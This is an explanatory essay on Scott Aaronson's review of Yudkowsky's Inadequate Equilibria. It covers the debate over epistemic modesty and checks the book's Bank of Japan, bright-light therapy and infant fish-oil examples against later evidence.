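# Scott Aaronson's review of Inadequate Equilibria and the debate over epistemic modesty

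## The review, the book and the view it attacks

*Inadequate Equilibria: Where and How Civilizations Get Stuck* is a short book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky asks when a person can reasonably expect to know better than experts and institutions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, released it on 16 November 2017, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reviewed it on his blog, Shtetl-Optimized, the same day. The economist Robin Hanson, the blogger Scott Alexander and several others also wrote about the book that autumn, and much of the debate was about how far people should defer to others' opinions.

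Aaronson works at the University of Texas at Austin on quantum computing and on computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Yudkowsky founded MIRI and writes on artificial intelligence and decision theory. In the review, Aaronson contrasts his own decision to stay in academia with Yudkowsky's dropping out of high school.

Aaronson calls the book "a little gem" and one of the best things Yudkowsky has written. He says he too has been obsessed with its question of whether it is ever rational to act as though you know better than the leading experts, and how to answer the voices, including your own, that call you a crackpot for doing so. He summarises Yudkowsky's answer as saying that a contrarian (someone who holds a view that the recognised authorities reject) will usually fail when competing with a crowd for money, status or fame, but has a better chance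 where bad incentives stop an institution from acting on what many of its own experts may already know. Aaronson has two criticisms, one about obstinate officials and one about the last third of the book, and describes them as "both relatively minor compared to what I loved about it."

Yudkowsky had begun posting the book's seven chapters online in late October. According to MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”*, the early chapters are about how a society comes to neglect obvious improvements and what an individual should do about it, and the last three are about the habit of mind that Yudkowsky calls modesty.

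### Efficient, exploitable, adequate

Yudkowsky opens his argument, in the chapter *Inadequacy and Modesty*, with an old joke. Two economists are walking along a street when one notices a $20 bill on the ground. The other says it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up already. On a quiet street, the second economist is being silly. Such bills are rare, but when Yudkowsky asked twenty youngish people whether they had ever found one in the street, five had, one of them twice. Anyone who sees one should pick it up without worrying about whether their eyesight is better than everyone else's. But if the bill had been on the floor of Grand Central Station in New York for several hours, the second economist would have a point. Crowds of people who would have wanted it would have walked past, so it would probably be fake or glued down.

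The same reasoning applies to rewards other than money. In *Book Review* (2017), Scott Alexander imagines a first-year biology student who has an insight into the structure of DNA that seems worth a Nobel Prize. She is almost certainly wrong, or someone else has already had the idea, because thousands of professional biologists would like that prize and the clue was in a freshman textbook.

Yudkowsky builds three terms on this. A price is *efficient* relative to you if you can't predict its average movement, though it may still move a lot. Suppose you think a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying where it is. The expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0, so you have no reason to buy or sell. Heavily traded shares come close to being efficient because anyone who spots an error can make money by trading on it, and the trading corrects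 the price. Efficiency is relative to you because a company insider may see a mispricing that you can't.

A system is *exploitable* if someone can profit from its errors, and people seeking that profit tend to remove them. Some systems make plain errors that nobody can profit from. Yudkowsky's example is the housing market of an imaginary town, Boomville, where 10,000 houses are for sale. Twenty thousand fools believe that prices there can only rise. Ten thousand hedge fund managers think that the shale-oil business may collapse and take house prices down with it. If the houses were shares, the managers would sell them short by borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later for less. Their selling would add to the supply and lower the price now. But nobody can borrow a particular house and sell it, so the managers can only stay away while the fools bid against one another until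 the price drives half of them out. The market is inefficient because the price is predictably too high, but only people who already own a house there can exploit the error, by selling. Underpriced houses are rarer than overpriced ones because any investor can buy them, so an ordinary buyer has good reason to question an asking price.

Fees can also keep a wrong price from being corrected. At one point in the 2016 American presidential election, the betting market PredictIt gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning, while BetFair, a bigger international market, gave her 80%. Someone free to trade on both could have bought a Clinton share on PredictIt for 60 cents and a Trump share on BetFair for 20 cents, and collected a dollar whichever candidate won. Yudkowsky looked into buying the Clinton shares. PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and capped each contract at $850.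 After fees and income tax, his expected return would have been little more than $30. He says the two prices would have been the same without the fees and limits.

A society is *adequate* at producing some good if it has already taken the cheap, visible opportunities to produce it. Adequacy is defined for a given input and output. If people have already used every obvious way of saving 10,000 lives for $100,000, then that part of society is adequate at that rate. If an obvious way remains unused, it is inadequate at that rate. Yudkowsky's favourite examples of inadequacy are Japan's monetary policy and the medical treatment of winter depression.

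People in an inadequate system may be competing as hard as they can, but for something other than what the system is supposed to produce. Yudkowsky warns beginners against the Free Energy Fallacy, which is roughly the reasoning that if a system is meant to cook omelettes and its omelettes are terrible, a good cook could walk in and take over. But if the people inside are competing for journal space and grant money, the cook will lose, because a newcomer has to beat them at that and better omelettes hardly help.

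### Why bad arrangements last

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of lasting failure into three categories, "somewhat arbitrarily" by his own account. In one, the decision-maker gains nothing by deciding well. A central banker, for example, gets no bonus when the economy grows. A scientist who runs the large, dull study needed to confirm someone else's finding gets little credit, because journals and history books reward the discoverer.

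In other cases, someone has the knowledge but can't convey it credibly to the people who need it. Economists usually explain this with used cars. A buyer would pay $10,000 for a sound car but can't tell it from a dud, and so offers $8,000. Some owners of sound cars then decide not to sell, so more of the cars for sale are duds, and the next buyer offers even less. Alexander adds a thought experiment about the stock market. Suppose Congress barred anyone from investing more than $1,000. The few people who knew that a stock was underpriced would each invest their $1,000, and the price could still stay wrong forever. They could sell their advice instead, but so could frauds, and the public couldn't tell them apart.

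The remaining cause gives the book its title. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no participant can gain by changing course alone, given what the others are doing. It need not be a good situation. Yudkowsky's example is Craigslist, the classified-advertising site. A rival site might suit every user better, perhaps because buyers and sellers could rate each other on it, but whoever moved there first would find nobody to trade with. If all the users moved on the same day, they would stay, because the new site would then be an equilibrium too, and a better one. An *inadequate equilibrium* is a stable arrangement like this one, which is worse than an available alternative but which no participant gains by leaving on their own.

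Yudkowsky uses a toy model of academic research to show how something valuable can be lost to such a trap. The model contains only researchers and funders, and a project needs one of each.

The researchers want citations, so if a visible project will yield at least 2 citations per workday, say 80 for 40 days' work, one of them is sure to take it. That is far more than a typical paper gets (he suggests 10 citations for a year's work as a possible average), because the threshold is meant to mark an opportunity too good for the whole field to pass up. Suppose first that the funders are altruistic and will pay for anything that yields one quality-adjusted life year, roughly a year of life in good health, per $100. Nobody takes on a project that would yield 1,000 of those years per dollar, 100,000 times what the funders require, if it would bring hardly any citations. But a single researcher who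 cares more about health than about citations can change this, since the funders will pay for the project. A second such researcher takes the next most neglected project, at perhaps 500 years per dollar, and the backlog begins to shrink.

Then Yudkowsky replaces the saints with funders who want prestige. He measures prestige in "microHawkings", after Stephen Hawking, and supposes that some funder will always accept 20 of them per dollar, so that a whole Hawking costs $50,000. A project now has to offer both 2 citations per workday and 20 microHawkings per dollar. Some project might yield 100 healthy years per dollar, but neither great citations nor great prestige. An altruistic researcher who wants to do it probably can't find a funder, and an altruistic funder probably can't find a qualified researcher, because the other side still follows its ordinary incentives. The project would need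 both, and they would have to find each other in a profession that, Yudkowsky says, matches researchers to funders far less well than a stock exchange matches buyers to sellers.

The model shows that an enormous benefit can go unrealized even when everyone responds sensibly to their own incentives, and that adding one good person may change nothing. He made up the numbers, so the model doesn't measure anything about real universities. It is also dangerously easy to apply. Yudkowsky himself warns that anyone who relaxes their self-doubt even slightly can invent a similar story about almost any institution.

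### Modest epistemology

*Inadequate Equilibria* becomes a polemic when it turns to self-doubt. Yudkowsky uses *modest epistemology*, or modesty for short, to mean the view that you should distrust your own reasoning when it departs from the opinion of experts or of most people. The term covers a fairly diverse set of positions with similar motives. MIRI describes their common core as the view that people should not take their own reasoning, or their reasoning about that reasoning, at face value when they meet disagreement or novelty.

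The most extreme version he quotes comes from *Philosophical Majoritarianism* (2007), a post by the software developer Hal Finney on the blog Overcoming Bias. A reader who responded the same day, 20 March 2007, in *Believing in the Majority* (2007) suspected that Finney meant it as a thought experiment, but Finney does give a proper argument for it. He says that people are biased and overconfident and that he cannot trust himself to notice his own errors, so on most issues he will take the average opinion of humanity as a better guide to the truth than his own judgement.

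Finney asks his readers to picture everyone's opinions on an issue as a bell curve, with the average opinion at the peak and the truth somewhere to one side. A person does better than the average only if their opinion is nearer to the truth than the peak is. Those people's opinions all lie on the same side of the peak as the truth, and less than twice as far from the peak as the truth is, so they are always fewer than half of everyone. Their share depends on how far the average is from the truth relative to the spread of opinions. On a normal curve, if the average misses the truth by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), about 34% of people do better than the average. If it misses by a tenth of a standard deviation, only about 8% do. Finney therefore thinks majority opinion is the best guide on issues where people's views and biases vary a good deal and largely cancel out.

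Finney allows that the majority can be wrong. He proposes starting from the majority opinion and leaving it only for very strong reasons. The fact that your own view seems sound to you does not count as one. Most people reject this doctrine, which counts against it by its own standard. Finney replies that most people do follow the crowd on many questions, including ones their survival depends on. He adds that overconfidence could hardly have led him to a doctrine that requires him to give up his own judgement.

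Yudkowsky takes the central argument for modesty to be one that he heard from an Oxford advocate of effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who look for the most good per dollar. You hear someone assert X, which seems wrong to you, and you conclude that their standards of reasoning are poor. But they have heard you assert Y, which seems wrong to them, and they can conclude the same about you. Both of you observe one and the same fact, that you disagree, and this fact cannot tell either of you who reasons better. Nor does it help much that you feel competent, since the other side may feel so too. (The speaker later said that Yudkowsky had misunderstood, and he admits this in a footnote to *Inadequacy and Modesty*.)

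An epistemically modest person who thinks an institution has made a mistake will first ask how likely it is that they would be the one to notice. Yudkowsky would have them first ask who stands to gain by correcting the mistake and whether anyone else is allowed to try.

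## When an outsider can know better than the experts

Aaronson accepts this framing, and his summary of the book amounts to the rule that a contrarian should expect to fail in open competition but has a better chance against an institution with bad incentives.

Aaronson imagines a "random blogger" who argues in detail that the Bank of Japan's policy is insane. He thinks this claim is plausible from the start, because even insiders who knew the blogger was right would find it hard to act. He would find it less plausible if a blogger claimed that IBM's shares were mispriced, or that there was an easy proof of P≠NP, the most famous unproved conjecture in computer science. Anyone who spots a mispriced share can trade on it, and anyone who finds the proof can publish it and become famous.

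The rule helps you judge how surprising an institution's error would be, but not whether it has made one. Yudkowsky writes in *Inadequacy and Modesty* that it would have been no surprise to find the Bank of Japan competent. So an outsider still has to get the economics or medicine right. There is later evidence on both of the book's main examples.

### The Bank of Japan

Aaronson treats the Bank's error as settled, saying it "actually happened in a case Yudkowsky recounts". The dispute was over monetary policy, which is how much money the central bank creates and what interest rates it sets. Aaronson mistakenly calls it fiscal policy, which concerns taxes and public spending.

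Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote to an earlier report that he wouldn't use Japan to estimate how fast an advanced economy can grow, because its central bank wasn't creating enough money. A friend he calls John asked how he could know that. Japan's slump might have other causes, such as an ageing and shrinking population, few women in paid work, or heavy regulation. Yudkowsky had taken the criticism from economists' blogs, after deciding to trust the economists who thought the central bank was wrong, including Scott Sumner.

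Less than a month later, in April 2013, the Bank set out to double the money supply. It had a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and was under heavy pressure from a new prime minister, Shinzo Abe. According to Yudkowsky, real GDP (national output adjusted for inflation) had been trending downward but immediately grew by 2.3%. He takes this as the amount by which a shortage of money had held Japan's output below capacity, and he puts the country's lost growth at trillions of dollars.

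It isn't obvious that creating money should have this effect. The Bank does it by buying government bonds from commercial banks and crediting their accounts with it. Normally they would lend the money out and interest rates would fall. But Japanese rates had been near zero since the end of the 1990s, so the banks had little to gain from lending more. Shioji (2026) explains in *Reflecting on Japan's "Transcendental" Monetary Policy* that the new money piled up unused. The policy could still work through expectations, because borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation. If people expect prices to rise by 2% a year, a loan at 0% has a real rate of −2%, and borrowing to invest looks attractive. The Bank promised 2% inflation within two years.

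Matthew Barnett later checked the story against official data in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (Barnett, 2023). He found that real GDP had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop in the global recession, and saw no significant change in the trend after Kuroda took over. He also found no substantial, sustained inflation until 2022. Barnett objected that Yudkowsky had presented the episode as a proven case of knowing better than the experts, when the data didn't support that claim. He didn't conclude that the Bank had been wrong to create more money.

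The economists Hausman and Wieland (2015), in *Overcoming the Lost Decades?*, give growth figures that explain how the two accounts can differ so much.

| Period | Real GDP growth (% a year) | Growth per person aged 15–64 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–2007 average | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2008–12 average | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2013 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 2014 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Yudkowsky's 2.3% figure is correct for the year to the last quarter of 2013. His falling trend appears only if you start in 2008, just before the worst of the global recession. But in April 2014 the government raised the consumption tax from 5% to 8%, and output shrank that year. From the end of 2012 to the middle of 2015, real GDP grew by 0.9% a year, slightly less than the average for 1993–2007.

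Growth looks a good deal better once you allow for the shrinking working-age population. Output per person aged 15 to 64 grew by 2.4% a year over those two and a half years, faster than in the United States (1.8%) or Germany (1.1%). Hausman and Wieland warn that some of the early growth was probably a rebound from a recession in late 2012. They say Abe's whole programme has had modest effects on output so far, but they think its monetary part most likely passed a cost-benefit test.

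Sumner also replied to Barnett. He still believed that the policy had raised real GDP for a time, and he pointed to higher share prices, lower unemployment, and growth that held up better after the 2014 tax rise than after a similar one in the 1990s. In Sumner's view, Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. But he agreed that the figure of trillions of dollars was too high, saying that extra money doesn't change how much a country produces in the long run.

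In December 2024 the Bank published a review of its monetary policy over the previous 25 years, which the governor, Ueda (2024), summarised in *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*. He said the unconventional measures had pushed up economic activity and prices "to some extent", and that their overall effect so far appeared to be positive. Along with government spending and better conditions abroad, they had helped to end deflation in the mid-2010s, but inflation then stayed below 2% for years. Economists told The Japan Times (2024) that the review neglected side effects such as looser fiscal discipline and delays in restructuring weak industries.

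There are three separate questions here: whether policy before 2013 was too tight, how much that cost, and whether the events after 2013 tested Yudkowsky's claim.

He was probably right that money was too tight. Sumner, Hausman and Wieland, and the Bank's own reviewers all think that easing did some good, and Barnett doesn't dispute it, though the Bank's reviewers were judging their own institution's policy. But tight money doesn't fully explain Japan's slump, and John's alternative explanations were reasonable. In *Japan's Economy and Monetary Policy*, the Bank's deputy governor, Himino (2025), lists among the causes of deflation the debts left by the collapse of the 1980s bubble, the banking crises that followed, and the shrinking population.

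The cost looks smaller than Yudkowsky claimed. In *Measuring Policy Effects since the Introduction of Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing*, Haba, Izawa and colleagues (2025) used the Bank of Japan's model of the economy to simulate what would have happened without the easing. They estimated that the easing raised the level of real GDP by an average of 1.3 to 1.8% from 2013 to mid-2023. Japan produced about $5 trillion a year in 2013, so that is very roughly $65–90 billion a year, or $650–900 billion over the decade. You could get to trillions by adding the losses of earlier years or assuming that a bolder policy would have achieved much more, but Yudkowsky doesn't set out any such calculation.

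The episode was a poor test. The change in policy was large, and by early 2015 the monetary base (cash plus banks' deposits at the central bank) had risen from 25% of GDP to 57%. But it didn't bring the promised 2% inflation, so anyone who favours easy money can say that Japan didn't ease enough. Fiscal policy was also changing, first towards stimulus and then towards higher taxes. Hausman and Wieland's best evidence of cause and effect is how markets reacted on days when the Bank made announcements. On 31 October 2014, when it expanded its purchases, the yen fell 2.8% against the dollar and share prices rose 4.3%, although the state pension fund announced on the same day that it would buy more shares. Such moves are good evidence that investors took the policy seriously, but they don't measure how much more Japan produced as a result.

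The case therefore supports a milder version of Aaronson's rule than he seems to have had in mind. A central bank probably persisted in a costly mistake until an election forced a change, and a careful reader of blogs could have picked a sensible critic. But the same reader then overestimated the cost of the mistake and took one good year as proof. The case was also an easy one for a contrarian because Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank too, as Yudkowsky found while writing the book. He concedes that any idea of his that a government adopts will be among his most respectable by the standards of modesty.

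### A hundred and thirty light bulbs

The other example comes from the comments on Aaronson's review. A reader asked whether the book had anything on discovering something new, as opposed to being right when the experts are wrong. Aaronson mentioned treating seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter, with a huge amount of artificial light. He wrote that the amount was "way more than the published studies ever tried" and called the treatment another instance of the $20 bill on the ground.

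Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, had severe seasonal affective disorder. An hour a day in front of a light box, the usual treatment, hadn't worked, but a holiday in the Chilean sun had. Yudkowsky concluded that she needed more light and spent about $600 on 130 LED bulbs, split evenly between the living room and her bedroom. Her symptoms mostly went away in the winter of 2015, but only partly the next winter, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. He could find no published study of the idea, which didn't surprise him given what friends in medical research had told him about their field. He said he would be "moderately surprised" if the treatment worked reliably, but he expected it to work often enough to be worth trying for people with severe cases that had resisted other treatment.

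Several readers of the chapter discussed whether medicine could have missed something so simple. One quoted an article by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, who wrote that drug developers seldom explore doses formally in late-stage trials, and that failure to find the right dose was a major reason for rejecting drugs. Another thought that anyone claiming to be the first to try brighter lights was probably wrong. The same reader added that a cheap remedy that nobody can patent might work and still never reach family doctors.

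The book led to a proper trial. In *Preprint is out! 100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, the researchers thank Yudkowsky for inspiring it and for helping them find funding. (Lumens measure the total light a lamp gives out. An ordinary household bulb gives about 800, so Brienne's 130 bulbs also came to roughly 100,000.) Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2022), in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, randomly assigned patients to one of two treatments for four weeks. One group spent at least six hours a day in a very brightly lit room at home, and the other sat in front of a standard light box for 30 minutes a day. The patients rated their symptoms on a standard questionnaire at the start, after two weeks and after four. All 62 who began treatment were still available at the end, and nobody reported a significant adverse effect.

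Both groups improved considerably, and by about the same amount. Within the bright-room group, patients with brighter rooms tended to improve more, and the researchers think that even more light would probably help. But that analysis was exploratory and compared patients who had not been randomly assigned to brighter or dimmer rooms. The trial also had no untreated or placebo group, so it can't separate the effect of light from the effect of expecting to get better.

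This is a respectable result for an amateur's idea, but it doesn't support the claim that he had found something better. Half an hour at a light box seems to help patients as much as six hours in a very bright room, though some may prefer not to sit still. Yudkowsky's actual prediction, about people whom other treatments had failed, remains open. The light-box patients in this trial did well as a group, so most of them can't have been like Brienne. Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, have published a plan for another trial, which compares the light box with an LED and reflector that produce parallel rays, as sunlight does, and light up a whole room. They haven't yet reported results.

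The idea wasn't entirely new, either. Light-therapy rooms were already the most common way of giving patients bright light in Sweden when *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder* (2008) appeared. The researchers randomly assigned 50 adults with seasonal depression or a milder form of it to treatment in such a room or to a three-week waiting list. In the analysis, 13 of the 24 treated patients improved by half or more, compared with none of the 24 on the waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they aren't being treated, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance.

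SBU, the Swedish agency that assesses medical technology, described these rooms as well established but found no satisfactory controlled studies of them. Swedish clinics had adopted whole-room light without much testing, while Yudkowsky could find nothing about his version, which used more light and provided it at home for much of the day instead of in sessions at a clinic. Aaronson may well be right that nobody had published a trial of that much light. But a profession can leave an idea untested because nobody gains by testing it, or because the idea wouldn't add much to what patients already get, and an outsider will find it hard to tell which.

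### Recognising the right expert

Yudkowsky did no original science in either example. In the Japanese one he only chose whom to believe, and Jacob Lagerros, another commenter on Aaronson's review, thought this was the core of the book. He quoted Yudkowsky's claim that identifying the correct expert in an existing dispute takes far less work than making an original contribution to a healthy field. Lagerros wondered whether this was related to P≠NP, and whether Yudkowsky would be wrong if P equalled NP.

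P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. For example, a completed giant sudoku is easy to check, but nobody knows a quick method that will complete every grid. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for some problems in NP, which is the conjecture that P≠NP. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly.

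Aaronson agreed with Yudkowsky's point and called it "broadly P≠NP-like". He explained that if P equalled NP, writing a program that efficiently generates correct contrarian ideas would be no harder than writing one that efficiently recognises them. He added that someone who thinks computers can't even recognise a good contrarian idea could deny that the formal problem is relevant. He joked that the discussion was academic anyway, "since of course P≠NP in reality".

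The comparison is a good one as far as it goes, but it takes for granted that you have a reliable way to check. A completed sudoku is right or wrong by rules that anyone can apply. A layman comparing two economists has no such rules, and falls back on their track records and on whether the argument seems to hold together. That is what Yudkowsky did with Sumner, and it served him better for choosing an economist than for judging how much the Bank's mistake had cost. (Robin Hanson doubts that readers can reliably pick the right side at all.)

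A commenter called wolfgang argued that the main part of the problem comes before deciding whether to defy the experts, in finding out what the leading ones think. He said experts often disagree on new and complicated questions, such as global warming, where Richard Lindzen and Roy Spencer dissent from the majority. Aaronson answered that the experts there are overwhelmingly on one side. Lindzen represents "like 3% of the field", so Yudkowsky's question of whether to defy the experts applies with full force. Aaronson didn't reply when wolfgang asked how he had arrived at that figure. Wolfgang argued that counting expert opinion properly would require knowing which journals to trust and understanding the articles well enough to say which side each one supports. Most people, he said, leave this to Wikipedia, a newspaper or a favourite blog.

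The Bank of Japan illustrates wolfgang's point much better than climate does, since the major scientific academies have publicly stated their positions on climate and a layman can look them up. Yudkowsky defied the experts if "the experts" means the Bank's governing board. But if it also includes Ben Bernanke and the other eminent economists who had criticised the Bank, he was siding with one group of experts against another, and it's unclear whether he was a contrarian.

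### Aaronson's own field

Aaronson also asks whether theoretical computer science is inadequate. He thinks it has some built-in protection. It is full of well-defined open problems, and anyone who solves one gets the credit, even a total outsider. Researchers need no expensive equipment and no approval from the review boards that oversee research on people, so there is almost no barrier to entry. His rule implies that outsiders should not expect easy discoveries in such a field.

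Aaronson asks of his own field, theoretical computer science, "why didn't we invent Bitcoin? Why didn't we invent quantum computing?" His colleagues had laid some of the intellectual foundations for both, but people from outside the field finished the work. One commenter answered that quantum computing needed a kind of mathematics that physicists understood better. Another pointed out that nobody knows who invented Bitcoin, so it could have been a theoretical computer scientist. A third asked why a theoretical computer scientist would have used a false name and avoided the field's usual outlets.

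Aaronson suspects that the field may value "mathematical pyrotechnics" too highly compared with simple but revolutionary insights. A commenter who had reviewed papers for the field said that people welcome a short proof if the problem has been open for a long time, but that otherwise a reviewer may decide the problem was too easy. Being open to newcomers doesn't help much with this, because they have to satisfy the same reviewers. Competition can make a field very good at solving hard, recognised problems without making it better at noticing simple ideas that nobody has posed as a problem.

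Some of Aaronson's colleagues tried to change this by founding a conference, Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS), to make room for such ideas. Aaronson has enjoyed taking part in it, but he doesn't think it has changed the field's norms much. He writes that ITCS "converged to look a lot like the rest of the field."

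## Aaronson's objections to the book

Aaronson agrees that smart, well-meaning people can produce terrible results together, but he doubts that this explains more than a small minority of cases. When he looked for the cause of his own struggles with bureaucracies, he says, about two thirds of the time he found an "empty skull", meaning one identifiable person who could have solved the problem alone, without making anyone worse off, and chose not to. He doesn't think that he or his friends would have been as obstinate in the same job.

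Aaronson's two-thirds figure is an injured party's estimate from memory, and he doesn't say how many cases he has in mind. He counts only cases in which a bureaucracy had made his life miserable for no reason he could see. That leaves out the officials who bent a rule for him and the refusals that turned out to make sense. He also had to judge from the outside what the official stood to lose by helping.

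If his experience were typical, anyone facing a senseless refusal should try a different official before blaming a Nash equilibrium. Organisations could also do a lot of good just by choosing their staff better. But empty skulls wouldn't necessarily cause two thirds of the harm, because an official who blocks a refund hurts one traveller, while the failures that interest Yudkowsky can hurt a whole country.

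One commenter on the review asked whether the official would have gained anything by helping. If not, doing nothing was the easiest course. This is a fair objection to Aaronson's wording, since helping always takes some effort, and it matches one of the book's own causes of failure, the decision-maker who gains nothing by deciding well. But it doesn't answer most of his point. Many people will spend two minutes helping a stranger, and treating those two minutes like the risk of losing a job doesn't explain why one official helps and another doesn't. Another commenter, Dave, suggested that one person's competing goals might settle into a bad equilibrium of their own, but this describes obstinacy in the book's terms without explaining it.

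Douglas Knight thought that Aaronson had mistaken the book's subject. He wrote that it is about "systems that know rather than systems that do", and that it is a reply to people who ask how you dare to have ideas of your own, not an explanation of why an office treated you badly. Knight added that the Bank of Japan had only shown an extreme form of a tendency common to central banks, so one person's quirks wouldn't explain it. This is the best of the replies, and it describes most of the book accurately, but it is less accurate about the long dialogue on infant nutrition, which is largely about why nobody acts on what some people already know.

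### Blankfaces

Aaronson returned to the subject on 2 August 2021 in *On blankfaces*, a post about a word he had long used with his family. He defines a blankface as "anyone who enjoys wielding the power entrusted in them to make others miserable" while acting like a cog in a broken machine. This is a much stronger claim about motive than the empty skull, which described only a refusal to help. His examples include an administrator who kept returning a travel claim with demands for more bank details until Aaronson gave up, and a lifeguard who made his daughter retake a swimming test she had passed the year before. The girl met the standard again, but the lifeguard disliked her stroke and failed her.

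Many readers thought Aaronson was attacking anyone who sticks to rules, so the next day he added a test based on how an official responds when told that a rule is absurd. An official who defends the rule may be wrong but isn't a blankface, and neither is one who agrees that it's absurd but says they lack the authority to change it. A blankface ignores the argument and restates the rule with apparent delight.

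David Karger and Andrew Hirsch defended strict rules as a protection against favouritism. Hirsch warned that an official who gives way to a good argument will probably give way to a relative too. Aaronson answered Karger that blankfaces use their own discretion and then hide it behind rules, which is why he likes standardised tests. The lifeguard fits this description, since by Aaronson's account she made up the rule on the spot.

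A commenter called walruss raised a harder case for Aaronson. Walruss had worked for a state agency that issued licences for everyday activities and put every applicant with a criminal record through a long series of hearings. It turned down about one of them a year. Walruss used to tell frightened callers not to worry, until one of them mentioned the conversation in a letter of complaint and the agency put walruss on probation. For the next six months, walruss only recited the official notice to callers in a monotone. Any of them who applied Aaronson's test would probably have taken walruss for a blankface. Dave Lewis similarly suggested that an official's apparent delight might only be relief that a hopeless conversation is nearly over. The test relies on how an official behaves towards the public, and fear of a manager can produce the same behaviour as a love of power.

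Nick Nolan described a friend and hero of his, a senior doctor who pushes people to get vaccinated, stops listening when they argue, and may even enjoy it. Aaronson replied that you can't identify a blankface without asking who is right, and that the vaccinators are right. But then the accusation depends on the accuser having the facts right. Later that month Aaronson wrote that the officials who had delayed covid vaccines for children should be tried for manslaughter. He retracted the remark in a note added to the post (Aaronson 2021, *Archive for August, 2021*), because he had overestimated children's risk of dying by a factor of five to ten. He still thought the case for authorising the vaccines was overwhelming.

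He also told Nolan that finding a blankface is a kind of relief, like finding the bug in a piece of code, because after all the talk of "inadequate equilibria" someone is finally responsible. This is a reason to be careful with his two-thirds figure, since someone who stops searching once they reach a person to blame will find a person behind most problems.

Other readers blamed the organisation. One called Mike thought that the system and its leaders deserved much of the blame, and that the answer was to build more robust systems. One obstinate person can do lasting damage only where nobody else can easily overrule them, and it is easier to create a right of appeal than to improve someone's character. Aaronson can accept this advice without giving up his answer, because he was asking about the cause rather than the remedy. When another reader asked whether individuals or systems were the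 problem, he called it a chicken-and-egg mystery, because blankfaces build the systems that reward more blankfaces.

A story from JimV, another commenter, counts against the idea, in the spirit of the book, that only institutions sheltered from competition can keep such people. His landline had failed, and he borrowed a stranger's mobile phone to report it to Verizon. The agent refused to send a technician until JimV had walked around his apartment checking things while on the line, which he couldn't do on a borrowed phone in a shop. He bought a cheap mobile and called again, and a second agent agreed at once. Verizon has competitors, though customers may not find it easy to leave. The two agents presumably worked under much the same rules and incentives, so the difference probably lay in the people. This is only one anecdote, but it includes a comparison, which Aaronson's stories mostly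 lack.

### Feeding babies through a vein

Aaronson calls the infant-nutrition dialogue the high point of the book. In it, two humans try to explain to a visitor from another planet why American babies keep dying for lack of the right fat. One of the humans says there is "no single individual villain", so the case is a good test of Aaronson's objection.

Some babies can't digest food, so doctors keep them alive by feeding them through a vein. The fat they receive is an emulsion of tiny oil droplets in water. The standard American emulsion, Intralipid, contained soybean oil, while a European one, Omegaven, contained fish oil. Many babies fed this way for weeks developed liver disease. Doctors suspect the omega-6 fatty acids and plant sterols in soybean oil, which may promote inflammation and the build-up of fat in the liver. Fish oil is rich in omega-3 fatty acids and has no plant sterols.

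Scott Alexander had repeated the book's version of the story in *Book Review*, and in 2021 he used it again to attack the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A reader then sent him a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, which suggested that fish oil was no better. He checked the story and published what he found on Astral Codex Ten as *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*. His main source was a speech by Kathleen Gura, the pharmacist at Boston Children's Hospital who did most to get Omegaven approved.

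In 2002 Gura needed an emulsion for a child who was allergic to soy. The FDA let her import Omegaven within 48 hours, and the child got better. She asked Mark Puder, who was studying the liver disease in mice, to humour her by trying the leftover emulsion. It prevented the disease. She and her colleagues wrote almost twenty grant proposals, but funders kept telling them that everyone knew the fats weren't to blame. The manufacturer, Fresenius, wouldn't pay for research either. In 2004 a surgeon, Rusty Jennings, asked them to try it on Charlie, a baby who needed intravenous feeding to survive but whose liver was failing because of it. Charlie recovered.

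This was compassionate use, meaning treatment with an unapproved drug because the patient has no good alternative. The FDA later allowed it for other babies, suggested that Gura apply for regular permission to study the drug, and paid for a small trial. Only the manufacturer, Fresenius, could seek full approval, and it didn't want to because the disease was rare, the product cheap and the process expensive. Gura started what she called a media war to persuade the company. By her account, Fresenius applied in 2012. The FDA approved Omegaven on 27 July 2018.

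The blogger Kevin Drum read the same speech and drew the opposite conclusion. He pointed out on Jabberwocking that Gura had complained about funders, journals, other doctors and the manufacturer, but hardly at all about the FDA, which had helped her throughout. He put the wait for approval at six years, counting from the application. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten, cutting his original figure of twenty years of delay to between five and ten, but he still blamed the approval system. He imagined a board that must license every news story before publication, in a process that takes ten years and costs $100 million. A reporter who has found lead in a city's water might warmly thank the board's staff for their help, but the board would still be the reason nobody heard about the lead for ten years.

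Drum is right about the staff and Alexander is right that the requirement did harm, but neither point settles how much of the delay the requirement caused. Nobody at the FDA made the funders turn down Gura's proposals, and doctors elsewhere could get Omegaven before it was approved. According to the FDA's *Omegaven Intermediate Size Patient Population IND Packet* (2018), a doctor with several patients had to file a treatment plan, get an ethics board's consent, order the drug from Hamburg and report to the agency every year. The FDA told doctors that permission for a single patient often took less than a week. The worst restriction was that babies could get the drug only if they already had the liver disease and other treatments had failed. Alexander remembered a rule like this but couldn't find the document.

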